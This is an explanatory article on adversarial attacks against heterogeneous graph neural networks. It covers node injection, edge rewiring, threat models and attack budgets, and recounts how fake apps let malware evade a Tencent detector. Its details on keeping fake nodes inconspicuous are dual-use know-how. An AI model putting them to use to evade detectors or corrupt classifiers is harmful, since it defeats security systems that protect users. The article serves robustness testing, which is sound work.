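# Fake nodes in heterogeneous graphs: how injected nodes and edges degrade node classification, and how to test for it

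## Heterogeneous graphs and the models that classify their nodes

A heterogeneous graph, often called a heterogeneous information network, has more than one type of node or edge. The usual example is a bibliographic database, whose nodes are papers, authors and subjects. Some edges join a paper to its authors, and others join it to its subject. Film databases, online shops and knowledge bases can also be represented as heterogeneous graphs.

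A graph neural network (GNN) predicts something about a node, such as the research field of a paper, from the node's own features and those of the nodes around it. A heterogeneous graph neural network (HGNN) does the same while distinguishing between types of nodes and edges. Because each prediction depends on the surrounding nodes, someone who can only add entries to the database may still change the model's predictions for existing entries. Researchers call this attack node injection. The attacker adds fake nodes, with features and edges, and leaves every existing node and edge unchanged. How far the damage spreads depends on how the model gathers information from a node's neighbours, which HGNNs do in two different ways.

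### Types, relations and the schema

A heterogeneous graph is $G = (V, E, F)$, with a node set $V$, an edge set $E$ and a feature set $F$. A map $\phi: V \to T$ gives each node its type, and a map $\psi: E \to R$ gives each edge its type. The graph is heterogeneous when $|T| + |R| > 2$. A graph with one node type and one edge type is homogeneous.

*HeTa* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks that carry over from one HGNN to another, splits the edges and the features by type, which also helps in work on fake nodes. Each edge type, or relation, $r$ has its own adjacency matrix $A_r$, with one row and one column for every node in the graph. The entry $A_r[i,j]$ is 1 if an edge of type $r$ runs from node $i$ to node $j$, and 0 otherwise. Each node type $\tau$ has its own feature matrix $F_\tau$, with one row per node of that type and $d_\tau$ columns. The number of columns can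 differ between types. For example, a paper's features might be keyword counts, while an author's might be something else.

In the academic graph, $T$ holds paper, author and subject, and $R$ holds paper-author and paper-subject. The schema lists these node types and the edge types allowed between them. *Higher-Order Attribute-Enhancing Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2021) presents it as a small directed graph that summarises the large one. The schema also restricts the matrices. In *Blackknife*, a paper on rewiring attacks, Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026) set to zero every entry of $A_r$ that pairs node types the relation does not join. The paper-author matrix therefore cannot link two authors, and a fake author that obeys the schema can attach only to papers.

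### Few labels, one graph

Node classification means predicting a class for every node of one type, the target type. In the academic graph the target type is the paper, and the classes are research areas. Labels are scarce. In the version of the ACM citation graph that Wang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network*, built, 600 of the 3,025 papers carry labels for training, 300 serve for validation and 2,125 for testing. The training loss adds up errors over the labelled training papers only:

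$$L = -\sum_{i \in V_{\text{train}}} \ln p_i(y_i)$$

Here $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class $y_i$ of paper $i$.

In the transductive setting, the test papers are still in the graph during training, with their features and edges visible and only their labels hidden. *Are we really making much progress?* (Lv, Ding and colleagues, 2021) uses this setting for its Heterogeneous Graph Benchmark, with 24% of the labels for training, 6% for validation and 70% for testing, while all edges stay available. Papers on both sides of the split share authors and subjects, so dividing the graph would remove many of the connections that the model is supposed to use. The features of the unlabelled papers are also useful because so few papers have labels.

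Wang, Ji and colleagues point out that the number of parameters in their model does not grow with the graph, and that the trained model can therefore process nodes it has never seen. This is useful for databases that keep growing, but it also means that a fake node added after training can still be included in the computation.

### Metapaths, and a graph small enough to check by hand

No edge joins two papers in the academic graph, because every edge has an author or a subject at one end. Papers are linked indirectly, through metapaths. A metapath is a sequence of node types in which a relation joins each type to the next, and together these relations form one composite relation between the first type and the last. The metapath paper-author-paper (PAP) links papers that share an author, and paper-subject-paper (PSP) links papers on the same subject.

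Some metapaths are more informative than others. In an example from Wang, Ji and colleagues, *The Terminator* connects to *The Terminator 2* through a shared actor and to *Birdy* through the year 1984. The shared actor is a better clue to genre than the shared year.

Take a graph with three papers and two authors, a cut-down version of the illustration that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, use. Paper p1 has authors a1 and a2. Author a1 also wrote p2, and a2 also wrote p3. Leaving subjects aside, the paper-author block of the adjacency matrix, with rows p1, p2, p3 and columns a1, a2, is

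$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M M^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying relation matrices in the order of the metapath counts the paths. The top row of the product shows two PAP paths from p1 back to itself (one through a1 and one through a2), one path to p2 and one to p3. A node's metapath-based neighbours are the nodes where these paths end, so p1's PAP neighbours are p1, p2 and p3. Papers p2 and p3 share no author, so they are not PAP neighbours of each other.

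Papers differ on whether to keep the counts. Wang, Ji and colleagues treat the neighbours as a plain set, in which p1 appears once. *MAGNN* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) counts a neighbour once for every path that leads to it, so p1 appears twice in its own neighbourhood.

### Models that aggregate along metapaths

HAN, the heterogeneous graph attention network of Wang, Ji and colleagues, takes a list of manually chosen metapaths and works in two stages. Before the first stage, it projects each node's raw features $h_i$ into a common space using a learned matrix for that node's type, giving $h'_i$.

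Node-level attention then handles one metapath $\Phi$ at a time. For each neighbour $j$ of node $i$ the model computes a score from the two projected vectors. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, turns them into weights $\alpha_{ij}^{\Phi}$ that are all positive and sum to one. The output is a weighted sum of the neighbours' features:

$$z_i^{\Phi} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N_i^{\Phi}} \alpha_{ij}^{\Phi}\, h'_j\Big)$$

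Here $N_i^{\Phi}$ is the set of metapath-based neighbours of $i$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. For p1 under PAP, the sum runs over p1, p2 and p3. If their scores were 1, 0 and 0, the weights would be about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Links to authors a1 and a2 determine which papers are in the sum, but the authors' features are not used.

Semantic-level attention combines the metapaths. HAN passes each node's vector $z_i^{\Phi}$ through a small neural layer, compares the result with a learned vector $q$, and averages over the nodes:

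$$w_{\Phi} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V} q^{\top} \tanh(W z_i^{\Phi} + b)$$

A second softmax turns the scores $w_{\Phi}$ into weights $\beta_{\Phi}$, and the final representation of node $i$ is $\sum_{\Phi} \beta_{\Phi} z_i^{\Phi}$. Because each score is an average over nodes, each metapath gets one weight for the whole graph, so HAN cannot weight authorship more heavily for one paper and subject more heavily for another.

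Wang, Ji and colleagues tested HAN's two kinds of attention by removing each in turn on ACM, with PAP and PSP as the metapaths. They measured Macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over classes. With a 20% training share, the full model scored 89.40, compared with 88.15 when all neighbours had equal weights and 89.04 when both metapaths did. With a 60% share, the version with equal metapath weights scored 90.00 and the full model 89.51. Semantic-level attention seems to add little here, and most of HAN's score comes from the metapath neighbourhoods themselves.

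Two other models use metapaths differently. MAGNN, from Fu and colleagues, encodes each path as a whole, so p1-a1-p2 contributes the features of a1 as well as those of p2, and then applies attention over the paths. *Graph Transformer Networks* (2019) introduced GTN, which learns metapaths instead of needing a hand-picked list. Its layers learn weighted mixtures of the relation matrices and multiply them together to produce metapath graphs. GTN then runs ordinary graph convolution, a normalised average over neighbours, on these graphs.

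Models that use a set of neighbours weight them differently from models that count paths. Zhang and colleagues isolate this difference by assuming that all nodes have identical features, so that feature differences cannot affect the attention weights. HAN then gives each distinct neighbour the same weight, whereas MAGNN and GTN weight neighbours by the number of paths. On the small graph, HAN assigns 1/3 each to p1, p2 and p3, while MAGNN and GTN assign 1/2 to p1 and 1/4 each to p2 and p3.

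### Models that aggregate over relations

The other family does without metapaths and passes information along single edges. Its simplest member is RGCN, the relational graph convolutional network of Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One layer computes

$$m_{i,r} = \frac{1}{c_{i,r}} \sum_{j \in N_i^r} h_j, \qquad h_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(W_0 h_i + \sum_{r \in R} W_r\, m_{i,r}\Big).$$

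The layer takes node $i$'s vector $h_i$ as input and outputs $h_i^{\text{new}}$. $N_i^r$ is the set of nodes joined to $i$ by relation $r$, and each relation has its own weight matrix $W_r$. The matrix $W_0$ multiplies the node's own vector. The constant $c_{i,r}$ is usually the number of neighbours under $r$, which makes $m_{i,r}$ the average of their vectors. The two directions of an edge count as separate relations, so "writes" and "written by" each have their own matrix.

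After one layer, p1's vector contains half of a1's transformed features, half of a2's, and its own. Features from papers p2 and p3 reach p1 only in the second layer, after the first has added p2's to a1's vector and p3's to a2's. HAN passes p2's features to p1 in a single step and skips the author, while RGCN needs two steps and mixes p2's features in a1's vector with those of a1's other papers.

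RGCN trailed the best baselines on two datasets in which the labelled nodes connect only through hubs (nodes with very many edges). Schlichtkrull and colleagues suspected that averaging with a fixed constant was part of the reason. They proposed learned attention weights instead, which later relation models use. In HGT, the model of *Heterogeneous Graph Transformer* (2020), the attention parameters for an edge depend on its type and the types of the nodes at its two ends. SimpleHGN, from Lv and colleagues, starts from the graph attention network (GAT), a model for homogeneous graphs, and includes a learned vector for the edge type in the attention score. It also adds residual connections (each layer's input is added to its output) and normalises the final vector.

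### Whether the choice of model matters

On clean graphs, modelling node and edge types helps less than one might expect. Lv and colleagues reran 12 published HGNNs with their official code and found that plain GAT, which ignores types, matched or beat most of them. On ACM in HAN's original setting, GAT reached a Macro-F1 of 92.08, against 90.94 for the rerun HAN. Earlier comparisons had given GAT only a single metapath graph or a sampled graph, which discarded much of its input.

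Yang, Zhao and Shen (2025), in *Are Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks Truly Effective for Node Classification?*, repeated the exercise with 20 models on 21 datasets. A carefully tuned RGCN outscored most of the others, even after they were tuned the same way. The paper concludes that architecture has no causal effect on performance. That is stronger than the results support, since a few models still outscore RGCN by some tenths of a point, and it is safer to conclude that the gaps are small.

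Types carry information, but models vary in how much they need it. When Yang and colleagues merged all relations into one, RGCN's Macro-F1 on one version of the DBLP bibliography fell from 94.65 to 87.00. But Lv and colleagues had measured 93.83 for GAT, which ignores types, on what appears to be the same version. They suggest that the features of different node types already differ enough to reveal the type, so a model with attention may recover much of the information lost by merging relations.

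These results do not hold on altered graphs. Zhang and colleagues tested several trained models on ACM with the same attack, which added edges between existing nodes. A type-blind graph convolutional network lost about 3 points of accuracy, while HAN, MAGNN and GTN lost 28 points on average.

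## Stating the threat model: what the attacker wants, knows and can change

Zhang and colleagues measured the 28-point loss for one particular kind of attacker. An attacker who can only register new papers might do more or less damage. A test therefore starts from a threat model, a description of the attacker that determines what the tester may do. *GHAttack*, by Li, Liao and colleagues, describes its threat model under the headings of goal, knowledge and capability. It helps to specify the timing separately, because attacking a trained model and attacking its training data are different optimisation problems.

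### Which nodes, and which wrong class

A global attack aims to lower accuracy over all test nodes, while a targeted attack aims to make the model misclassify specific nodes. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern (the trigger) in the training data so that the model gives any node carrying it a label the attacker chose, and classifies other nodes normally.

The literature also uses "targeted" in a second sense, for attacks that must produce a particular wrong class. Li and colleagues call GHAttack non-targeted, and Gao and colleagues call Blackknife untargeted, because any wrong class counts as a success, although both attacks aim at one chosen node at a time. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2024) also accept any wrong class in *HGAttack*, but they call their attack targeted because it aims at chosen nodes. A threat model is clearer if it states which nodes the attacker wants misclassified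 and, separately, whether they must be assigned to a particular class.

The attacker's goal also affects how to interpret a score. Zhao and colleagues picked 500 targets in each dataset and altered the graph separately for each one, starting from the original every time. With one changed edge per target, HAN's Micro-F1 on ACM (the F1 score over all nodes pooled) fell from 91.20 to 16.20. That figure pools results from 500 altered graphs, and HAN did not do that badly on any single one of them. A global attacker has to find one altered graph that works against all the test nodes at once, which is much harder, so scores from the two kinds of attack should not be ranked together.

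### Before or after training

Evasion alters the graph after training, when the model's parameters no longer change. Poisoning alters the graph on which the model trains. Write $G$ for the original graph, $G'$ for the graph with fake nodes and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. $L_{\text{train}}$ is the training loss, and $L_{\text{att}}$ measures how wrong the model is on the nodes under attack. The two objectives are

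$$
\begin{array}{lll}
\text{Evasion:} & \displaystyle\max_{G'}\; L_{\text{att}}(\theta^*, G') & \text{with } \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta, G) \\[8pt]
\text{Poisoning:} & \displaystyle\max_{G'}\; L_{\text{att}}(\theta^*(G'), G') & \text{with } \theta^*(G') = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta, G')
\end{array}
$$

The evasion line follows the objective of Wang and colleagues in *HeTa*. They also limit $G'$ to at most $\rho N$ fake nodes, where $N$ is the number of original nodes and $\rho$ is the injection rate, and allow each fake node at most $K$ edges. The same limits can apply to poisoning.

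The lines differ only in the graph in the training term, but because of that difference, poisoning requires far more computation. An evasion attacker trains once and then searches for a good $G'$ with the parameters fixed. In poisoning, every candidate graph has its own trained parameters, so an exact search would need a full training run for each candidate. This is why people call poisoning a two-level, or bilevel, problem. Unlabelled fake papers add no term to the training loss, but they still affect training because they change the neighbourhoods of the labelled papers, and with them the parameters that minimise the loss.

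An attack described as "bilevel" is not necessarily a poisoning attack. Gao and colleagues use the term for Blackknife, an evasion attack whose inner problem trains a detector to tell altered neighbourhoods from clean ones and leaves the victim model unchanged.

On a live system, evasion can turn into poisoning. *αCyber* (Hou, Fan and colleagues, 2019) describes an Android malware detector at Tencent that retrains every day on newly labelled apps. Fake nodes in such a graph are an evasion attack until the next training run, when any that remain become part of the training data. It therefore helps to know how often the model retrains before choosing between the two objectives.

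### White, grey and black boxes

In the white-box setting of Li and colleagues, the attacker knows the whole graph, the training labels, and the victim model's architecture and parameters. In their grey-box setting, the attacker still knows the graph and the training labels but nothing about the victim model. The attacker then usually trains a surrogate model on the same graph, uses its gradients to design the attack, and hopes the attack also works on the victim.

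An attacker who doesn't know the victim model can often attack it successfully using a surrogate. Li and colleagues attacked ten HGNNs with up to five edge changes per target. On ACM, the average Micro-F1 fell from 90.82 to 36.07 when the attacker had the victim model, and to 48.01 when the attacker had only a different HGNN as a surrogate. On IMDB and two DBLP tasks, not knowing the model also weakened the attack by only about 7 to 10 points. Keeping the model secret seems to offer little protection once the attacker has the graph and the labels.

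"Black box" has no settled meaning. Li and colleagues say their grey-box setting is the same as the one that *Transferable Structure-based Adversarial Attack of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls "non-strict black-box". Wang and colleagues call HeTa a black-box attack because the attacker cannot see the target model's parameters or architecture, but the attack starts by training a surrogate on the clean graph with its labels. Zhao and colleagues give their attacker the same access and call the setting grey-box.

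HeTa's attack loss, as Wang and colleagues write it, requires even more knowledge. It compares the surrogate's predictions for the test nodes with their true classes, but grey-box access covers only the training labels. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by using the surrogate's predictions in place of the true classes. It is reasonable to assume that attackers know the true class of a target that belongs to them, as malware authors do with their own apps, but much less reasonable in a global attack on thousands of other people's papers.

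Blackknife gives the attacker a more limited view of the graph. The attacker sees only the edges attached to the target nodes, and the features of the targets, their neighbours and a limited pool of candidates for new edges. The attacker also cannot see the victim model's predictions. Gao and colleagues are more generous with labels. They attack a random 10% of the target-type nodes, and their surrogate trains on the true labels of all of them. Other work uses "black box" for an attacker who may query the victim and read its predictions. RL-S2V, a reinforcement-learning attack for homogeneous graphs that Gao and colleagues use for comparison, needs this access.

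The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box describe what the attacker knows about the model, and mostly assume that the attacker can see the graph. The attacker in αCyber doesn't fit any of them. Hou and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm completely but sees only part of the data, because nobody outside the company can see every user's phone. A tester can describe the attacker more precisely by stating how much of the graph the attacker sees, which nodes' labels are available, what the attacker knows about the model, and whether the attacker can query it.

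### New nodes, written as extra rows

The last part of the threat model is what the attacker may change. Almost anyone can open an account, submit a paper or publish an app, but changing another person's entry requires that person's password or the cooperation of whoever runs the database. Wang and colleagues make this argument for node injection and object that some earlier attacks need "elevated permissions" to alter the graph's structure or the training data.

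In the academic graph, let $M$ again be the paper-author matrix, now for $n_P$ papers and $n_A$ authors. This is the rectangular form that Li and colleagues use. Adding $k$ fake papers gives

$$
M' = \begin{pmatrix} M \\ B \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F'_P = \begin{pmatrix} F_P \\ X \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The matrix $B$ has $k$ rows and $n_A$ columns, with a 1 wherever a fake paper lists an author. $X$ holds the fake papers' features, in the same $d_P$ columns as the real ones. The paper-subject matrix also gains $k$ rows, while the features of authors and subjects do not change. Node injection requires $M$ and $F_P$ to stay unchanged in the upper blocks. Under the schema, a fake paper cannot link to a real paper or to another fake one. The attacker can choose only $B$, $X$ and the new rows of the paper-subject matrix.

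Wang and colleagues write the same operation with a square matrix over all nodes:

$$
A' = \begin{pmatrix} A & E \\ E^{\top} & E_0 \end{pmatrix}
$$

Here $E$ holds the edges between original and fake nodes, and $E_0$ holds the edges among fake nodes. For fake papers, the schema leaves $E_0$ empty, and in the paper-author relation $E$ can have entries only in its author rows, where it equals $B^{\top}$. The square form is convenient for models that treat all nodes together, but code that searches over $E$ has to block the forbidden entries, or it may join papers directly to papers. The rectangular form does not contain these entries.

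The three-paper graph from earlier shows what an extra row does. Suppose a fake paper p4 lists both authors, so that $B = (1 \;\; 1)$. The PAP path counts become

$$
M'M'^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} MM^{\top} & MB^{\top} \\ BM^{\top} & BB^{\top} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The upper-left block is unchanged, so the real papers keep all their links to one another. But p4 is now a PAP neighbour of all three.

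A fake author adds a column $c$ to $M$ instead of a row, and the path counts between papers become $MM^{\top} + cc^{\top}$. If the fake author's papers are p2 and p3, then $c = (0, 1, 1)^{\top}$, and p2 and p3 become PAP neighbours for the first time. This is still node injection by definition, because no existing edge has changed. In a real database, though, somebody would have to add the fake author's name to the author lists of two existing papers, which is the sort of editing that node injection is meant to avoid. HeTa picks the type of each fake node at random from the two node types that the attacked relation connects, so it can add either a row or a column. If a test is meant to be realistic, its designer should consider who would have to approve each new edge as well as each new node.

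### Fake apps around a piece of malware

In αCyber, the attacker adds only edges that it could plausibly make. The graph connects about 1.39 million apps to 70,184 phones, 331 system functions (APIs) that apps can call, and the developers' signatures and companies. The detector learns a vector for each node with metapath2vec, which uses random walks along metapaths. A support vector machine then classifies the apps from their vectors.

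The attacker has a new malicious app and some previously infected phones, which install whatever apps a remote server sends them. The attack, HG-Attack, adds fake apps to the graph. The attacker develops these apps, so they can choose which APIs the apps call and have the infected phones install them without needing access to anyone else's app.

Hou and colleagues noticed that the more malicious neighbours an app has along the metapaths, the more likely it is to be malicious. The fake apps therefore have to connect the new malware to benign apps. HG-Attack first spreads the known labels along the edges to score each node's probability of being malicious. It then builds fake apps one at a time. Each calls APIs with low scores and is installed on both the infected phone with the lowest score and a phone that already has the malware. HG-Attack updates the scores after every fake app. It stops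 when the malware's own score is low enough or when there are 500 fake apps.

Over ten rounds, each with 100 new malicious apps, the average share that the detector caught fell from 97.1% to 41.9%. Fake apps with randomly chosen connections had almost no effect under the same limits, so the drop came from the choice of edges. Hiding one malicious app took a median of 298 fake apps on five phones, which is a tiny share of 1.39 million apps but still a lot to hide one. The experiment may overstate what an attacker can do, because it counts a phone as compromised if any app on it has the same developer signature as the malware.

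A larger test used all 3,673 malware apps from one day. The detector's F1 fell from 0.9599 to 0.5168, but only to 0.9308 when the fake apps were random. Deleting suspected fake apps from several copies of the graph and combining the results brought F1 back to 0.9350.

Hou and colleagues describe HG-Attack as both evasion and poisoning, because the malware evades the detector while the fake apps change the detector's training data. The two are hard to separate with this detector because metapath2vec has no vector for a node that was absent from its training, so it has to be retrained whenever new apps arrive.

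### Attacks that change edges between existing nodes

Most of the later attacks on heterogeneous graphs do not add or remove nodes. Zhang and colleagues, for example, train a graph convolutional network on a single metapath graph and use its gradients to choose new edges for the target. Zhao and colleagues object that the attacker must pick the relation in advance and may miss a better one.

Their own HGAttack trains one such network per metapath graph and combines the outputs with attention. It then computes gradients for every relation matrix, gives more weight to relations with larger gradients overall, and adds or deletes the target's highest-scoring edge. It repeats this until the budget runs out. More changes did not always strengthen the attack. Against HAN on ACM, Micro-F1 fell to 13.80 with three changes but was 19.60 with five. Zhao and colleagues suspect the attack had begun to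 overfit its surrogate.

Shang and colleagues' method uses attention weights on edges to guide its changes. Later researchers disagree about its goal. Wang and colleagues call it a global attack, while Li and colleagues group it with methods that compute a separate change for each target.

Li and colleagues designed GHAttack to be fast. It uses a trained generator to score possible edge changes for any target in a single pass, and a second model to reject new edges that look implausible, such as one between a paper on medieval literature and a machine learning conference. For about 13,000 DBLP papers, GHAttack took 28 minutes, not counting training, while HGAttack took more than 40 hours.

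Blackknife swaps edges. For every edge it deletes from a target, it adds another of the same relation, so a paper keeps the same number of authors and a check on the target's edge counts would not detect the change. With up to three swaps per target, it changed 76% of HAN's correct predictions on ACM.

Gao and colleagues also ran HGAttack against HAN on ACM, and their result is hard to reconcile with the original one. With two edge changes per target, HGAttack overturned only 19% of HAN's correct predictions, whereas Zhao and colleagues had reported that one change per target reduced Micro-F1 to 16.20. The two papers use different versions of ACM, and their implementations may also differ. Matching threat models are therefore not enough reason to assume that a score from one paper holds in another.

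| Attack | Goal | Timing | What the attacker knows | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-Attack, Hou and colleagues | Chosen malware classed as benign | Evasion and poisoning | The full algorithm, part of the data | Adds apps, with edges to APIs and phones |
| Attack of Zhang and colleagues | Chosen nodes, any wrong class | Evasion | Grey box | Adds edges in one preselected relation |
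| Shang and colleagues | Global or chosen nodes (accounts differ) | Probably evasion | White box and grey box | Edges between existing nodes |
| HGAttack, Zhao and colleagues | Chosen nodes, any wrong class | Evasion | Grey box | Adds or deletes edges |
| GHAttack, Li and colleagues | Chosen nodes, any wrong class | Evasion | White box and grey box | Adds or deletes edges |
| Blackknife, Gao and colleagues | Chosen nodes, any wrong class | Evasion | Targets' labels and direct edges, no access to the model | Swaps edges within a relation |
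| HeTa, Wang and colleagues | Global | Evasion | Grey box, though presented as black box | Adds nodes with edges |
| Backdoors, as a group | Chosen label for nodes with the trigger | Poisoning | Varies | Varies |

Apart from the backdoors, only HG-Attack and HeTa add nodes, and HG-Attack depends on the details of one malware detector. The results for the other attacks are a poor substitute for an injection test, because most of those attackers can delete edges. The version of ACM that Zhao and colleagues use has 3,025 papers and 3,025 paper-subject edges, one per paper on average. Deleting a paper's only subject edge removes all its paper-subject-paper (PSP) neighbours. An attacker who can only add fake papers can't remove those neighbours and has to outweigh them.

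## Setting the budget: how many nodes, of which types, with how many edges

An attacker who can only add nodes could outweigh any real neighbourhood by adding enough of them, so a test needs to limit how many can be added. HeTa sets an injection rate $\rho$, the number of fake nodes as a share of all original nodes of every type, and an edge budget $K$ for each fake node. Attacks on ordinary graphs often set the same two limits. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022), for example, takes the number of injected nodes and a degree budget as separate inputs.

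### HeTa's limits in numbers

Wang and colleagues test rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, with $K = 5$ edges per fake node on ACM and DBLP and $K = 4$ on IMDB. ACM has 10,942 nodes, so a rate of 1% allows 109 fake nodes (rounded down) and 545 fake edges.

| Graph | Nodes | Listed edges | $K$ | Fake nodes and edges at 1% | Fake edges at 1%, share of listed edges | Fake nodes and edges at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
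| ACM | 10,942 | 547,872 | 5 | 109 and 545 | 0.1% | 547 and 2,735 |
| DBLP | 26,128 | 239,566 | 5 | 261 and 1,305 | 0.5% | 1,306 and 6,530 |
| IMDB | 12,772 | 37,288 | 4 | 127 and 508 | 1.4% | 638 and 2,552 |

The shares in the table are half what they should be, because the listed totals count every edge twice, once in each direction. For DBLP, *Hierarchical Contrastive Learning Enhanced Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network* (2023) gives 19,645 paper-author edges, 14,328 paper-conference edges and 85,810 paper-term edges, which add up to 119,783, exactly half of the listed 239,566. The totals for ACM and IMDB probably count both directions too, since their 8 and 4 edge types fit relations that come in pairs. If each edge is counted once, the fake edges at 1% make up about 0.2% of the edges in ACM, 1.1% in DBLP and 2.7% in IMDB.

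Wang and colleagues describe $K$ as the graph's average degree (the average number of edges per node), but it does not match the counts they list. Dividing the listed edges by the nodes gives about 50 for ACM, 9 for DBLP and 3 for IMDB, so $K$ is a tenth of the average on ACM and slightly above it on IMDB. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) notes that many injection attacks cap a fake node's degree at the clean graph's average so that it does not stand out. HeTa's limit is much stricter than that on ACM and a little looser on IMDB.

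The average is also a poor guide when a graph has several node types. In DBLP, an author has 4.8 papers on average and a conference has about 716, so the overall average of 9 is not typical of either.

### Why the denominator matters

The injection rate does not depend on the number of nodes of the target type. *Homophily-oriented Heterogeneous Graph Rewiring* (2023) explains that the benchmark version of ACM, which HeTa attacks, uses the same papers as HAN's version but keeps the citations between them. It therefore has 3,025 target papers. *CITE* (2025) gives the same count, along with 5,835 authors and 56 subjects.

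If every fake edge ends at a different paper, a 1% budget of 545 edges directly reaches 18% of the papers. A 2% budget reaches 36%, and a 5% budget reaches 90%. An attacker who targets only the test papers, which number about 2,118 under the benchmark's 70% test share, can give each of them a fake neighbour with 2,735 edges. On DBLP, where the targets are 4,057 authors, a 1% budget of 1,305 edges could reach 32% of them, and a 5% budget of 6,530 edges could reach them all.

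These are upper limits. A fake paper that lists five authors has no direct edge to any real paper, and a fake neighbour does not always change a prediction. But "0.1% of the edges" and "18% of the papers" describe the same attack, and the second figure reflects its effect on the classifier's input much better.

The budget also depends on node types that the attacker may never use. HAN's version of ACM has 8,916 nodes by *CITE*'s count, so a 1% rate would allow 89 fake nodes. The benchmark version also includes terms and has 10,942 nodes, which would allow 109. The added terms give the attacker 20 more fake nodes against the same 3,025 papers. Switching versions has a larger effect on IMDB. *Space4HGNN* (2022) lists 21,420 nodes for the benchmark's IMDB graph, which would allow 214 fake nodes instead of 127.

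### Budgets per type, per relation and per target

DBLP has 20 conferences, so one fake conference increases the number of conferences by 5%, while one fake author increases the number of authors by about 0.02%. At a rate of 1%, the attacker could make all 261 fake nodes conferences, and the graph would then have 14 times as many conferences as before. Because HeTa picks node types at random, an attack on the paper-conference relation would create many fake conferences, which someone would very likely notice.

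The same goes for edges. DBLP's 1,305 fake edges are 1.1% of all its edges, but if the attacker made them all one type, they would be 1.5% of the paper-term edges, 6.6% of the paper-author edges, or 9.1% of the paper-conference edges.

Budgets per target matter most when comparing attacks. Wang and colleagues compare HeTa with two attacks that change edges around chosen nodes: FGA, which follows the gradient of the model's loss, and the attack of Zhang and colleagues. For each of these two attacks, they randomly pick as many test nodes as HeTa has fake nodes and allow five edge changes per test node. On ACM at 1%, this gives each attack the same total as HeTa, 545 edge changes. But the two attacks make their changes around only 109 papers, about 5% of the test set, while HeTa can spread its edges over five times as many.

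The score covers the whole test set, so the two baselines can lower it by only about 5 points unless the damage spreads to other papers. Zhang and colleagues' attack lowered HAN's Micro-F1 by 4.1 points, close to that limit, so that baseline may well have succeeded on most of the papers it was allowed to attack.

A test report should therefore give the number of fake nodes of each type, the number of fake edges in each relation, and how many fake edges the targets received. For DBLP, it might read: "The test added 40 fake papers (0.3% of papers) with five authors each, making 200 fake edges (1.0% of paper-author edges). No author is on more than one fake paper, so 4.9% of authors have a fake neighbour." These figures let a reader compare the test with another on a graph of a different shape.

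### Nodes that could pass for real

Two attacks with the same number of nodes and edges can differ greatly in how believable their nodes are. Fake nodes must at least obey the schema, but the schema does not limit how many edges of a given type a node has. For example, DBLP has exactly as many paper-conference edges as papers, which suggests one conference per paper. A fake paper linked to five conferences would obey the schema but still be obviously fake.

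HeTa could produce such papers because it attacks one relation at a time and chooses up to $K$ neighbours for each fake node within that relation. A fake paper made for the paper-author relation would instead have authors but no conference. A more realistic test would give each fake node a plausible number of edges in every relation that its type normally has.

The budget should also limit the fake nodes' features. ACM and DBLP use bag-of-words features, in which each column stands for a word. *Balanced Multi-Relational Graph Clustering* (2024) gives the ACM papers 1,870 such columns. A believable fake paper has a 0 in most columns and no negative or fractional word counts.

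Nodes without features of their own get one-hot vectors, each with a 1 in a column that belongs to that node alone. A trained model has no column for a new node, so a fake node must copy an existing node's vector, leave its vector empty or use a mixture that no real node has. Each choice is easy to detect, and testers should state which one they use.

Researchers working on ordinary graphs have tried several ways to keep features plausible:

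- Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2026), in *GRAPHTEXTACK*, an attack on graphs whose nodes carry text, sample each fake node's features from those of real nodes in a chosen class.
- Liang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Edge Node Injection Threats to GNN-Based Security Monitoring in Industrial Graph Systems*, keep each feature within a fixed range. On a product graph whose real features run from about −75 to 153, the fake ones stay between −20 and 20. This prevents extreme values but not impossible combinations of ordinary ones.
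- Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, limit how many feature columns may be above zero. Their training penalty, however, applies to the sum of the values, and their generator's outputs are always above zero. The limit on columns holds only if small values are rounded down to zero afterwards.

Edges between fake nodes need a separate rule. Lan and Yuan forbid these edges so that the attack stays inconspicuous. *Trust-But-Verify* (2026), which studies graph learning on data that users report privately, describes an attacker who connects fake nodes to each other to amplify the effect. In a heterogeneous graph, the schema determines which of these edges are possible. Fake authors can write fake papers, and where the graph has citations, fake papers can cite one another. An edge between two fake nodes counts toward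 the edge budget of both, so the total number of edges falls below the number of fake nodes times $K$. It is best to count these edges separately, because they need no real person's cooperation.

### What a degree plot can detect

Wang and colleagues call HeTa's changes unnoticeable because the degree distribution looks similar before and after the attack. At low rates, almost any choice of neighbours would give a similar distribution. On ACM at 1%, the attack adds 109 nodes and changes the degree of at most 545 others, together less than 6% of the graph. If all 545 are affected, each gains only one edge. At 5%, comparing the distributions is a more serious check, since up to 29% of the nodes could be new or have a new degree.

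Even then, some suspicious patterns would not show up. If all 109 fake nodes were authors of the same five papers, each paper would gain 109 authors, but the plot would change less than if the attacker had spread the edges out, because only five existing nodes would change degree. Pooling the node types hides other patterns. A fake DBLP conference with five papers has the same degree as many ordinary authors, although a real conference has hundreds of papers.

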